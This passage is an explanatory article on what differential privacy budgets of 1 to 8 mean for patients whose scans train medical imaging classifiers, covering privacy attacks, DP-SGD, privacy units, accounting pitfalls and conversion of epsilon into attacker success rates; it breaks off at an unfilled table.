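# What a differential privacy budget of 1 to 8 means for patients in medical imaging datasets

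## What differential privacy promises a patient whose scan is used

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change what an organisation releases from a dataset. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith defined it in 2006. The US Census Bureau and large technology companies have since deployed it, according to NIST, the US standards institute, and medical imaging researchers use it when training neural networks to read scans. A number called epsilon, or the privacy budget, sets the limit, and a smaller epsilon means stronger protection. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) report that epsilon is typically between 1 and 10 in practice, and they trained chest X-ray classifiers at 1 and at 8.

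Suppose a hospital uses a patient's chest X-ray, along with many others, to train a classifier that detects pneumonia. The hospital then puts the classifier online for anyone to download, but keeps the X-ray itself. What could a stranger with the classifier find out about the patient?

### Four kinds of attack

Membership inference means working out whether a known person's data was in the training set. The attacker already has a copy of the patient's X-ray, perhaps from an insurer's files, and runs it through the classifier. Networks tend to be more confident on images they were trained on than on new ones, so unusually high confidence is a hint that the X-ray was in the training set. To judge what is unusual, the attacker can train imitation models on other data and compare their confidence on images that were and were not in their training sets. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous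 Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes this method and adds that models trained on small hospital cohorts often memorize more, which makes the attack easier. *Membership-Doctor* (2022) points out that a correct guess reveals at least that the person was once a patient at that hospital.

That may be harmless, since people have chest X-rays for all sorts of reasons. But if the hospital trained the classifier only on patients from its HIV clinic, her presence in the training set reveals that she has HIV, which her X-ray does not show. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) makes the general point that knowing a patient's record helped train a model tied to a disease can reveal that the patient has the disease. How much membership reveals about a diagnosis depends roughly on the share of patients in the dataset who have the disease. If all of them have it,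 the attacker can be certain that she does too; if 30% have it, the attacker can put her chance at 30%, before taking anything else into account.

Worries of this kind have already changed policy in genetics. Studies that look for the genes behind a disease used to publish how common each DNA variant was among participants with the disease. Someone who had a person's genome could in theory use these averages to tell whether that person was in the disease group. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust then ended public access to such figures from the studies they fund, as Dwork and Roth (2013) recount in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*.

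Attribute inference means working out an unknown fact about a person, such as a diagnosis. Here the attacker might know that a patient's scan is in the dataset and want to learn the label her doctors gave it. This kind of inference doesn't require a neural network. Dwork and Roth give the example of one day's records from an urgent care centre, which may list only a few distinct diagnoses. A neighbour who saw a patient go in can narrow down her diagnosis without finding out which record is hers.

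Reconstruction means recovering all or part of a training image. *Medical imaging deep learning with differential privacy* (Ziller, Usynin and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work on hospitals that train a model jointly without pooling their scans. In that work, attackers could reverse-engineer the training process and recover images sharp enough to show a missing breast, a sign of past breast cancer.

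Re-identification means linking a record, or a model's output, to a particular person. Removing names does not prevent it. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney matched "de-identified" medical records to public voter rolls by sex, zip code and birth date, and identified the governor of Massachusetts. Near and Darais (2023) describe this case in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft that NIST finalized in March 2025. An attacker who reconstructs a head MRI can then try to identify the patient by rendering the face and comparing it with photographs.

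Researchers disagree about how much membership matters. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, consider membership inference of very low practical relevance because the attacker must already hold the image and learns only one bit (in or out), while an image contains millions. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) likewise warns that detecting membership is not in itself a privacy risk, especially when the training data contained no names. This seems about right for a large, mixed collection of chest X-rays, but wrong for the HIV clinic, where membership reveals a patient's diagnosis.

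### The definition

Write $D$ for the full set of training scans and $D'$ for the same set without the patient's X-ray. Training is a randomized procedure $M$, so two runs on the same data give two slightly different models. Let $S$ be any set of possible models, for instance all those that give her X-ray a pneumonia score above 0.99. Then $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every $S$,

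$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

In words: whatever kind of model one has in mind, the chance of getting it with her scan is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the chance of getting it without her scan, plus a small allowance delta. The inequality also holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped, so her scan cannot make any outcome much rarer either. (In their experiments Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, took the two datasets to differ in one labelled image. For a patient with several X-rays, it matters whether the guarantee covers one image or all of hers.)

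The limit loosens exponentially as epsilon rises. For an outcome with a 1 in 10,000 chance without her scan, the last column below gives the highest chance it could have with her scan, ignoring delta.

| Epsilon | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Highest chance with her scan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.07% |
| 4 | 55 | 0.55% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 30% |

An epsilon of 8 therefore allows a ratio about 1,100 times as large as an epsilon of 1 does, not eight times. If the outcome had a 1% chance to begin with, the factor of 2,981 allowed at an epsilon of 8 would rule out almost nothing.

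Delta is a small probability with which the epsilon limit may fail. Abadi and colleagues and Berrada and colleagues both advise keeping it below one divided by the number of records. This is because a procedure could publish each patient's scan outright with probability delta, otherwise ignore it, and still satisfy the definition with an epsilon of zero. With 224,000 X-rays, the size of the public CheXpert collection, and a delta of 1/224,000, this procedure would expose one patient's scan on average. The definition permits this all-or-nothing failure, but the usual training method does not fail in this way.

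Differential privacy compares the results with a patient's scan to the results without it, so it doesn't cover what other people's scans reveal about her. Dwork and Roth give the example of a smoker whose insurer reads a study showing that smoking causes cancer. His premiums may rise, but they would have risen even if he hadn't taken part, so differential privacy does not count this as a leak. Similarly, a classifier may learn from other patients' scans that a certain shadow goes with heart failure. Anyone who has this patient's X-ray can then use that knowledge to infer whether she is likely to have heart failure, whatever the value of epsilon.

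### One step of DP-SGD

The usual way to train a network under this limit is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), as described by Abadi and colleagues. Such training uses gradients. The gradient for one scan is a list of numbers, one per network parameter, that gives the direction in which to adjust the parameters to improve the network's performance on that scan. A raw gradient can reveal the scan. Berrada and colleagues reconstructed a CheXpert X-ray almost exactly from its raw gradient, but got something resembling random noise when they tried the same with a gradient treated by DP-SGD.

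A step begins with a random batch, which each scan enters with the same small probability, say 1 in 100. If the patient's X-ray is not in the batch, the step uses nothing of hers. If it is, the program computes her scan's gradient separately and clips it, meaning that it shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed bound $C$ down to length $C$. An odd-looking scan that would have pulled hard on the network now pulls no harder than the bound allows. The program adds up the clipped gradients $\bar g_i$, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry of the sum, divides by the expected batch size $L$, and moves the parameters $\theta$ a little way in the opposite direction:

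$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{L}\Big(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\Big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the move. Then it draws a new batch and starts again, often thousands of times.

Ziller and colleagues' 2021 experiment on children's chest X-rays helps show how this hides one patient while still letting the network learn. They used a bound $C$ of 1.0 and a noise multiplier $\sigma$ of 3.0. One child's gradient adds at most 1 to the sum, while the noise in any direction is typically around 3. A pattern shared by a hundred scans in a batch can add up to as much as 100, well above the noise. The whole training run had an epsilon of 0.52 at a delta of 1 in 100,000.

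For a given delta, the final epsilon depends on the noise multiplier, the sampling rate (batch size $B$ divided by dataset size $N$) and the number of steps $T$. Berrada and colleagues offer a rule of thumb:

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{B\sqrt{T}}{\sigma N}.$$

By this rule, doubling the noise halves epsilon, and quadrupling the number of steps doubles it. With the same batch size, noise and number of steps, a hospital with 1,000 scans would have 100 times the epsilon of one with 100,000. This is awkward for medicine, where developers trained most of the algorithms with US regulatory approval on fewer than 1,000 samples, as Ziller and colleagues noted in 2023.

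The rule is only good for rough proportions, and even those go wrong when there is little noise. For a run with a sampling rate of 0.01, a noise multiplier of 4 and 10,000 steps, the rule gives an epsilon of 0.25, but Abadi and colleagues calculate 1.26 at a delta of 1 in 100,000. Among the settings that Ziller and colleagues list for their 2023 attacks on models trained on RadImageNet, a large radiology collection, a noise multiplier of 0.67 goes with an epsilon of 1 and a multiplier of 0.34 with an epsilon of 8. About half the noise therefore goes with eight times the epsilon, though other settings may have differed as well.

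To calculate epsilon, developers use a privacy accountant, a program that tracks the accumulated privacy loss over all the training steps. It takes the random batches into account, because an attacker who cannot tell which batches held the patient's scan learns less from each of them. Steinke (2022) gives the proofs in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*. For the same 10,000-step run, an older theorem gives an epsilon of 9.34, while the accountant of Abadi and colleagues gives 1.26 because its proof is tighter. A stated epsilon is therefore a proven upper bound, and it is reliable only to the extent that the code matches the proof. Abadi and colleagues mention a common mismatch, which is that programmers usually shuffle the data and cut it into batches, while the proof assumes that each scan enters each batch independently.

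The definition implies that the same epsilon covers anything computed from the released classifier without going back to the scans, a property called post-processing. Composition also follows from the definition: the epsilons of separate releases from the same scans add up to a limit on the total. If a hospital releases a pneumonia classifier at an epsilon of 4 and later a heart-failure classifier at 4, the total epsilon for each patient whose scans were used in both is at most 8.

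### The worst-case attacker

The guarantee has to hold against nearly the strongest attacker anyone could describe. This attacker knows every other scan in the dataset and has a copy of the patient's X-ray. The attacker also knows the training code and all its settings, but not the random draws, has unlimited computing power, and can inspect the model after every training step. Abadi and colleagues even allow for an attacker who controls the rest of the training data. The attacker only has to find out whether the patient's scan was in the dataset, and is usually assumed to start out 50% sure that it was.

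The worst-case attacker probably does not exist. Ziller and colleagues argue that hospitals guard their data closely, and that an attacker who already had the scans would have little incentive to attack the model. Planning for this attacker is still useful because a limit that holds against them also holds against every weaker one, and the hospital need not guess which other datasets will leak over the next twenty years. But epsilon can be a very pessimistic measure of what a stranger with the finished classifier and a few X-rays could do.

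### Releasing a model and releasing images

The guarantee covers only what the hospital computed with noise, which here means the classifier's parameters. If the hospital also publishes the X-rays for others to train on, the classifier's epsilon does not limit the risk that someone recognises the patient from them, because no noise was added to those files. The same is true of a single X-ray printed as an illustration in the paper about the classifier. Near and Darais warn that a leak of the raw data, such as through a break-in, completely nullifies any guarantee for that dataset.

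Earlier stages of training can also fall outside the guarantee. Berrada and colleagues first trained their network on public photographs without noise, then used DP-SGD to adapt it to chest X-rays, so their epsilon covers only the X-rays. This hardly matters when the photographs are public pictures of everyday objects. But a hospital could train first on its own older X-rays without noise, then on newer ones at an epsilon of 1. It could truthfully report that epsilon for the newer scans, and a patient whose X-ray was only in the older set would have no guarantee.

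## Check what the stated epsilon covers

An epsilon of 8 can mean very different protection for patients in two different papers. The protection depends on what counts as one record, how the two datasets in the definition differ, which delta accompanies the epsilon, and whether the code did what the proof assumes. The reported epsilon may also not cover every use of the patients' scans. These details are usually in a paper's methods section or its code.

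### One image or one patient

The privacy unit is whatever counts as one record under the guarantee. Most work on images protects one image at a time, according to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating synthetic data. The guide says this is acceptable if each person contributed at most one image, but that otherwise it is better to protect all of a person's images together.

Patients often contribute several images to a dataset. Tayebi Arasteh, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis*, trained classifiers on 110,525 frontal chest X-rays from 67,205 patients in PadChest. That is an average of 1.6 per patient, though someone in intensive care may have an X-ray every day. The paper's introduction describes differential privacy as limiting the influence of "any single patient", but its methods section states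 that the formal guarantee applies per image, so the stated epsilon covers each image rather than each patient.

A paper may identify the unit its epsilon covers with a phrase such as "image-level", "sample-level" or "per-example". If it names no unit but uses standard DP-SGD, the unit is almost certainly one training example, because DP-SGD clips each example's gradient. When developers cut a CT scan into slices or a pathology slide into patches, one example may be only a small part of the scan or slide.

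A guarantee for one image still implies a weaker one for a patient with $k$ images. Imagine removing her images one at a time. Each removal can change the chance of an outcome by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so removing all of them can change it by $e^{k\varepsilon}$. The deltas add up as well, and each one after the first picks up a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ for every earlier removal. An image-level guarantee of $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ therefore becomes

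$$\Big(k\varepsilon,\;\; \delta\,\big(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + e^{2\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\big)\Big)$$

for the patient. This is the group privacy rule. The table applies it to a patient with five images, with a delta of 1 in 100,000 per image. The last two columns treat training as a single release with Gaussian noise. They give the highest accuracy open to an attacker who starts out 50% sure that the images were in the dataset.

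| Epsilon per image | Epsilon for five images | Delta for five images | Best accuracy, one image | Best accuracy, five images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.0009 | 55% | 75% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.03 | 60% | 90% |
| 4 | 20 | above 1 | 68% | 99% |
| 8 | 40 | above 1 | 80% | nearly 100% |

The rule gives no guarantee when delta is above 1, which can happen with fewer than five images. One of the PadChest classifiers had an epsilon of 8.2 at a delta of 6 in a million. For a patient with two images, the rule gives an epsilon of 16.4 and a delta of about 2%. For a patient with three, delta is above 1.

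The rule is pessimistic because it has to hold for every private procedure, including those whose protection can fail all at once. With Gaussian noise, protection weakens more gradually. Five clipped gradients can push the network up to five times as far as one, while the noise stays the same. With delta still at 1 in 100,000, the five-image patient's epsilon would be about 6 for an image-level epsilon of 1, and about 70 for an image-level epsilon of 8. The first still gives her some protection, but the second gives her almost no proven protection against the worst-case attacker. The guarantee is weakest for patients with the most images, who are often the sickest.

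Developers can avoid the problem by keeping one image per patient, though in PadChest this would discard 39% of the images. They can also make the patient the unit of privacy. *P3SGD* (2019), a paper on classifying pathology images, defines two datasets as neighbours if they differ by all the images of one patient. Patient-level training typically draws patients instead of images, combines the gradients from each patient's images and clips the combined gradient once. Since there are fewer patients than images, each is more likely to enter a batch. By the rule of thumb for DP-SGD, PadChest's epsilon would be about 1.6 times as high with the same batch size, noise and number of steps, but it would cover all of a patient's images together.

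When hospitals train a model jointly, the protected unit can be even larger. *Client-Level Differential Privacy via Adaptive Intermediary in Federated Medical Imaging* (2023) distinguishes a guarantee for one sample from a guarantee for one client, such as a hospital. A hospital-level epsilon covers all the images that a patient has at that hospital. If she also had scans at another participating hospital, her images belong to two units, and the stated epsilon covers each unit separately, not both together.

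### Neighbours, delta and the accountant

Authors also differ on what makes two datasets neighbours. Under add-or-remove, one dataset has one extra record, while under replace-one, the datasets are the same size and differ in one record. A replacement amounts to one removal and one addition, so it takes roughly twice the noise to reach the same epsilon, as Annamalai, Balle and colleagues explain in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024). For a single Gaussian release at a delta of 1 in 100,000, the same noise gives an epsilon of 8 under replace-one and about 3.5 under add-or-remove, so two papers could report these different values for identical training.

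A third definition, zero-out, replaces the record with a blank whose gradient is always zero. For DP-SGD with independently drawn batches, it means the same as add-or-remove but keeps the size of the dataset fixed. If a paper doesn't name its definition, add-or-remove is the best guess, since the usual analysis of DP-SGD relies on it, according to Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*

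Epsilons are only comparable at the same delta. The Gaussian noise that gives an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 1 in 100,000 gives an epsilon of 6 at a delta of 1 in 1,000, so a paper can report a lower epsilon by allowing a larger delta. PadChest's delta of 6 in a million is below one divided by its 67,205 patients, or about 15 in a million, but not by a wide margin. For patients with several images, the larger delta from the group privacy rule applies.

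The stated epsilon also depends on the accounting method used to calculate it. Chua and colleagues consider a run of 10,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 0.5 and a delta of 1 in a million. A newer method, based on privacy loss distributions, puts epsilon below 1.96, while an older one, based on Rényi differential privacy, puts it below 3.43. Both are valid upper limits for the same run, so using the older method can make comparisons of epsilon misleading but doesn't put anyone at risk.

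### Shuffled batches

Both of those figures assume that scans enter each batch independently (Poisson sampling). Chua and colleagues proved that epsilon for the same run is above 10.99 if the batches are shuffled instead. Reporting 1.96 for a run with shuffled batches would therefore understate epsilon by a factor of more than five. At a higher noise multiplier of 1.3, epsilon was below 0.031 with Poisson sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling.

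This is because shuffling makes it easier to work out which batch held the patient's scan. Under Poisson sampling, knowing whether her scan was in one batch reveals nothing about the next. In the 10,000-step run, which goes through the data about once, her scan has a 37% chance of never entering a batch under Poisson sampling, whereas shuffling puts it in exactly one. Shuffled batches are also all the same size, so the batch with her scan holds one fewer of the other scans. The worst-case attacker knows those other scans, and can therefore use even the batches without hers to help work out where hers must be.

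This proof uses artificial gradients that make the leak easy to see. To find out what happens in real training, Annamalai and colleagues ran privacy audits. In each one, they trained a model many times, with or without a target record, and an attacker guessed whether each run had used it. The attacker's error rates set a minimum for epsilon. For example, if the attacker detects the record in 50% of the runs that used it and raises false alarms in 1% of the others, epsilon is at least about 3.9, the natural logarithm of 50 (ignoring delta).

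In one experiment, researchers trained a small network on pictures of clothing with shuffled batches and a stated epsilon of 1. With batches of 100, the audit found an epsilon of at least 3.46. With batches of 1,000, it found at least 0.96, which is consistent with the stated value. Across all the experiments with ordinary shuffling, the measured epsilon was up to four times the stated one, though the gaps often appeared only with small batches and fairly strong attackers. Some programs instead cut the data into batches first and then shuffle only the order of the batches. The gap there was larger, with a measured epsilon of at least 1 for a stated epsilon of 0.1.

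*Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) reports that developers routinely calculate epsilon as if they used Poisson sampling, although few practical implementations do. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (January 2026) studies shuffling because people still implement DP-SGD that way in practice. Theorists are also analysing other ways of forming batches. For example, *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) gives tight upper and lower bounds for allocating records to steps at random.

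A reader should therefore look for the words "Poisson sampling" in the methods and a matching setting in the code. The PadChest study has both.

If a study shuffled its data, readers can replace the stated epsilon with a cautious one, calculated as if the study had gone through the data in a fixed order. Chua and colleagues show that shuffling is never less private than a fixed order. In a fixed order, each scan is used once per pass, so epsilon is easy to calculate from the noise multiplier and the number of passes. For example, a noise multiplier of 3 and 25 passes give an epsilon of about 8 at a delta of 1 in 100,000, whatever the batch size.

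### Uses of the data outside the budget

Developers usually train a model several times with different learning rates, clipping bounds and batch sizes, then keep the version that does best. Suppose they run 20 trials on the same patients at an epsilon of 1 each. If they count only the winning run, they will report an epsilon of 1, but adding up the epsilons of all 20 trials gives a limit of 20. If each trial were a single Gaussian release, a tighter calculation would give a total of about 5.4 at a delta of 1 in 100,000.

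Publishing only the winning model reveals less than publishing all 20, so the true figure may well be lower than 5.4. But the choice of winner depended on all 20 runs, and the proof for a single run doesn't cover that choice. If the trials used no noise, the final run's epsilon doesn't cover them either. A paper's stated epsilon is more reassuring if the researchers chose the settings on public data, fixed them in advance, or included the search in the budget.

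Choosing the best epoch (one pass over the training data) raises a similar problem. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) kept the epoch with the highest validation score and counted the budget spent up to that epoch. The PadChest study likewise reports epsilon at the selected checkpoint. But developers can only know that an epoch was the best by examining later ones, which also used the patients' scans.

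The safe figure is the epsilon at the last epoch the researchers examined. If the best epoch was the 25th of 100, the rule of thumb makes that figure twice the reported one. (The pretraining study sorts its results into brackets such as "at most 1", which would still be right if the whole run stayed within the bracket.) The choice of epoch probably reveals little about any one patient in the training set. But the reported epsilon doesn't cover patients in the validation set, because the program computes the validation scores from their scans without adding noise.

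Each paper correctly reports only its own epsilon, but later releases from the same scans also add to the total, which only the hospital can track.

Pretraining on patients' scans can leave a larger gap. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues pretrained networks on 153,255 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a chest X-ray collection, once with DP-SGD and once without, before adapting them to other datasets. With ordinary pretraining, the final epsilon covered only the patients in the new dataset. Private pretraining protected the MIMIC-CXR patients as well. The researchers find it hard to defend treating patient data as public. Readers can check for this gap in another paper by finding out where the starting weights came from. If they came from medical images, the patients in those images have a separate epsilon, or none if the pretraining was not private.

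### Errors in software and proofs

A reported guarantee can also be wrong. One study trained a classifier of tissue images across several hospitals and added Gaussian noise to the finished network's weights. *Federated learning and differential privacy for medical image analysis* calls that study's guarantee vacuous. The stated epsilon had no meaning because noise can hide one patient's effect on the weights only if the size of that effect is limited, and it isn't limited unless the program clips the weights first.

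Experts make mistakes of this kind too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) cites analyses that found that most implementations of the sparse vector technique, a well-known method, were not differentially private at all.

Cebere, Erb and colleagues audited 12 open-source libraries in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (February 2026). Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records the result of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset but forces those steps to return the same results. If anything else in the program changes, private data has bypassed the noise. The tool also checks whether one record can change the input to a noisy step by more than the library assumes.

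They found 13 privacy violations. One was in IBM's Diffprivlib library, whose logistic regression takes the list of possible labels from the data itself. If the labels were diagnoses, a single patient with a rare disease would add that disease to the list. In a synthetic data program from MOSTLY AI, two noisy steps each used privacy budget on the same column, but the program counted only one of them, so the true epsilon could be twice the reported one.

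The most important finding for imaging is that Opacus, Meta's widely used library for DP-SGD, calculates the expected batch size from the exact number of records in the dataset. Under add-or-remove, that number is private because it changes when one patient joins. The leak shrinks as the dataset grows. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) recounts an earlier audit on small datasets that measured an epsilon of about 2.5 where Opacus reported about 1.2.

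Cebere and colleagues found no violations in two other libraries for private training, JAX Privacy and TensorFlow Privacy. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove the libraries correct. The audit used small datasets, stopped at the first fault in each implementation and could find only faults that its test cases triggered.

Wang and colleagues extended the batch-size problem in May 2026, arguing that the standard proof for DP-SGD has a gap. After adding noise to the sum of the gradients, DP-SGD usually divides the result by the batch size. This step can't leak anything if developers fix the divisor in advance. But if the program calculates the divisor from the size of the dataset, one extra scan slightly increases it, which slightly reduces the noise in every parameter. The change is too small to see in one parameter, but a large network gives an attacker millions of samples of the noise,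 enough to measure its spread very precisely.

The PadChest study's network, for example, has 49 million parameters, so an attacker who could subtract the known gradients could estimate the spread of the noise to within about 0.01% from a single step. In a dataset of 1,000 scans, one extra scan would change the spread by about 0.1%, which is easy to detect. With 100,000 scans, the change would be too small to detect in one step, but an attacker who saw thousands of steps might still detect it. The standard analysis leaves out the divisor, so its epsilon doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

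The paper proves less than its title suggests. When every batch contains the whole dataset, the leak can exceed the standard limit. For ordinary small batches, the paper proves only a weaker guarantee than the standard one, which doesn't establish that more information leaks. The authors also audited four published training methods and found more leakage than the standard analysis allows in all of them, but only for single training steps on datasets of four and five images, because larger audits would have taken too much computing power. For realistic datasets they relied on calculations, which they acknowledge don't show that the epsilon for a full training run is too low.

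The guarantee depends on how the code sets the divisor. Opacus versions 1.0 to 1.5.4 use the expected batch size rounded down to a whole number, so an extra scan changes the divisor only when it raises the rounded number. At a sampling rate of 0.005, this happens for one dataset size in 200, and the standard guarantee holds for the others. Other programs divide by the number of scans that entered the batch, as the PadChest study's formula does. For such programs, the authors' calculations showed little difference from the standard guarantee on a dataset of 60,000 images.

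For most patients this gap is probably less serious than those left by an image-level guarantee or shuffled batches. When the divisor comes from the size of the dataset, the extra leak is the exact number of scans, which many papers print anyway. An attacker who knows every other scan can use that number to work out whether there is one more, but it is of little use to someone who doesn't know who else took part. The problem does not arise under replace-one or zero-out, because the number of records never changes. Developers who use add-or-remove can fix the divisor before they look at the data, or set Opacus to sum the gradients instead of averaging them. Readers should ask which library version and settings a study used, especially if it had only a few hundred scans.

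## Turn epsilon into an attacker's chances

Epsilon is easier to judge as a probability, such as the chance that an attacker correctly guesses whether a patient's scan was in the dataset. There are two ways to convert it, and their results can differ widely. For an epsilon of 8, the definition of differential privacy alone gives a maximum attacker accuracy of 99.97%. Taking into account that DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise lowers that maximum to about 80%.

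### What the definition alone allows

Take the worst-case attacker again, who must decide whether the training set included the patient's X-ray. However clever the method, it amounts to a list of models that lead the attacker to answer "in". The true positive rate (TPR) is the chance that training with her scan produces a model on this list. The false positive rate (FPR), or rate of false alarms, is the chance that training without her scan produces one. These are the two probabilities in the definition of differential privacy, with the list as the set $S$, so

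$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta .$$

At an epsilon of 1, an attacker who falsely detects a patient's scan in 1% of the training runs without it can correctly detect it in at most 2.7% of the runs with it. *That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) credits this limit to Hall, Rinaldo and Wasserman.

The definition also holds with the two datasets swapped, and for the models that lead to the answer "out". This gives the mirror image:

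$$1 - \text{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,(1 - \text{TPR}) + \delta .$$

The second inequality, the mirror image of the first, means that an attacker must miss her scan some of the time. At an epsilon of 1, under the first inequality alone, an attacker with a false positive rate of 37% could detect her scan every time. Under the second, that attacker must miss it in at least 23% of the runs that used it.

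Leaving out the second inequality makes the risk look larger. Erlingsson and colleagues use only the first to limit the attacker's advantage, here the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. At an epsilon of 1, their formula gives a limit of 63 percentage points. Using both inequalities lowers the limit to 46 points, which matches the figure from Berrada and colleagues.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the attacker's success rates on runs with the patient's scan and runs without it, so a coin flip scores 50%. The two inequalities allow the highest balanced accuracy when both kinds of error are equally common. Ignoring delta, each error rate is then $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, so the highest balanced accuracy is $1 - 1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$.

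Epsilon also limits how far a suspicion can grow. Suppose a colleague has a copy of the patient's X-ray and thinks there is a 1% chance that she attends the HIV clinic whose scans trained a classifier. The odds are 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, seeing the classifier multiplies these odds by the ratio between the chance of getting that classifier with her scan and the chance of getting it without. Ignoring delta, the ratio is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so a suspicion of $p$ can rise to at most

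$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}p}{1 - p + e^{\varepsilon}p}.$$

| Epsilon | Highest TPR at 1% false alarms | Best balanced accuracy | Highest level a 1% suspicion can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 55% | 98% | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 97% |

The ratio can't fall below $e^{-\varepsilon}$ either, so the classifier can't rule her out completely. At an epsilon of 1, a suspicion of 50% can rise to at most 73% or fall to no lower than 27%.

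On these figures, the attacker is left with real doubt at an epsilon of 1 but almost none at 8. Berrada and colleagues call the limit on error rates at 8 "nearly vacuous". They add that some procedures with an epsilon of 8 really do leak that much, so the limit is not just a result of loose algebra. For example, a program that reports whether the patient's scan is in the dataset, and gives the wrong answer once in every 2,982 runs, meets the definition with an epsilon of 8 and a delta of zero. Anyone who believes its answer will be right 99.97% of the time.

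### Why one epsilon overstates the risk of Gaussian noise

Unlike that program, DP-SGD blurs the patient's effect on the network with Gaussian noise, which a single pair of epsilon and delta describes poorly.

The same noise satisfies many pairs of epsilon and delta at once. A single Gaussian release with an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 0.00001 also has an epsilon of 4 at a delta of 0.025, an epsilon of 1 at a delta of 0.39, and an epsilon of 0 at a delta of 0.60. A delta of 0.39 looks too weak to advertise, but that guarantee can be more useful. For an attacker who accepts 10% false alarms, the pair with an epsilon of 8 allows a true positive rate of up to 99.97%, while the pair with an epsilon of 1 allows only $2.72 \times 0.10 + 0.39$, or about 66%. Both guarantees hold, so the attacker can't do better than about 66%.

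Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, found a gap of this size in a real training setup. They used the settings of an earlier image classifier trained on small photographs at an epsilon of 8. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the single pair of epsilon and delta appeared to allow a true positive rate of 99.95%, but their full calculation gave at most 61%.

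The reason is that the extreme ratio rarely occurs. With Gaussian noise at an epsilon of 8, a typical run that used the patient's scan multiplies the odds that her scan was used by about 4. The factor exceeds 2,981 in only about 1 run in 28,000. Epsilon at a small delta describes these rare runs, but the attacker's average success depends mostly on typical ones.

The colleague's 1% suspicion therefore usually changes much less than the limits in the table above. If the patient's scan was in the dataset, the suspicion would stay below about 2% in 99% of runs at an epsilon of 1, below about 4% at 2, 12% at 4 and 66% at 8. At an epsilon of 8, it would typically rise to about 4%, but it would pass 50% in nearly 3% of runs. That is still an uncomfortable risk for a patient of an HIV clinic, though far from near-certainty.

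Loose accounting can exaggerate the risk further. For one model that Erlingsson and colleagues examined, the tightest analysis gave an epsilon of 1 and an older one gave 12.3. At a 5% false positive rate, an epsilon of 1 limits the attacker's true positive rate to about 14%, while an epsilon of 12.3 allows more than 99.99%.

### The trade-off curve

A trade-off curve, written $f$, gives a more complete description by showing the attacker's best performance at every false positive rate. For each false positive rate $\alpha$, $f(\alpha)$ is the lowest possible rate of missed members, so the highest possible true positive rate is $1 - f(\alpha)$. Researchers call a guarantee in this form f-DP. A single pair of epsilon and delta also implies a curve, but that curve is made of straight lines and can lie far below the true curve for Gaussian noise.

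For Gaussian noise the curve has a simple formula. Suppose that all the attacker's evidence boils down to one number. Without the patient's scan, the number comes from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. With her scan, it comes from the same bell curve shifted to the right by $\mu$ (mu). The attacker's best method is to pick a threshold and answer "in" whenever the number is above it. A low threshold catches her scan more often but also raises more false alarms. Working through the probabilities gives

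$$\text{TPR} \le \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}) + \mu\big),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a draw from the unshifted bell curve falls below $x$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses that calculation.

A procedure satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with parameter $\mu$ if its trade-off curve is nowhere worse than this one. In a single release, $\mu$ is the patient's largest possible effect divided by the standard deviation of the noise. At a delta of 0.00001, an epsilon of 1 requires noise about 3.7 times as large as that effect, and an epsilon of 8 requires noise 0.6 times as large.

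The same formula limits an attacker who tries to pick the right patient from a list. Suppose the attacker knows that the training set contains the scan of exactly one of 1,000 equally likely candidates. A blind guess succeeds 0.1% of the time. Replacing the false positive rate in the formula with this 0.1% gives the attacker's highest possible chance of success with the classifier, as proved below. The table assumes Gaussian noise and a delta of 0.00001, except in the last column, which uses only the epsilon and delta pair.

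| Epsilon | $\mu$ | Best balanced accuracy | Highest TPR at 1% false alarms | Right patient from 1,000 | Right patient from 1,000, pair alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
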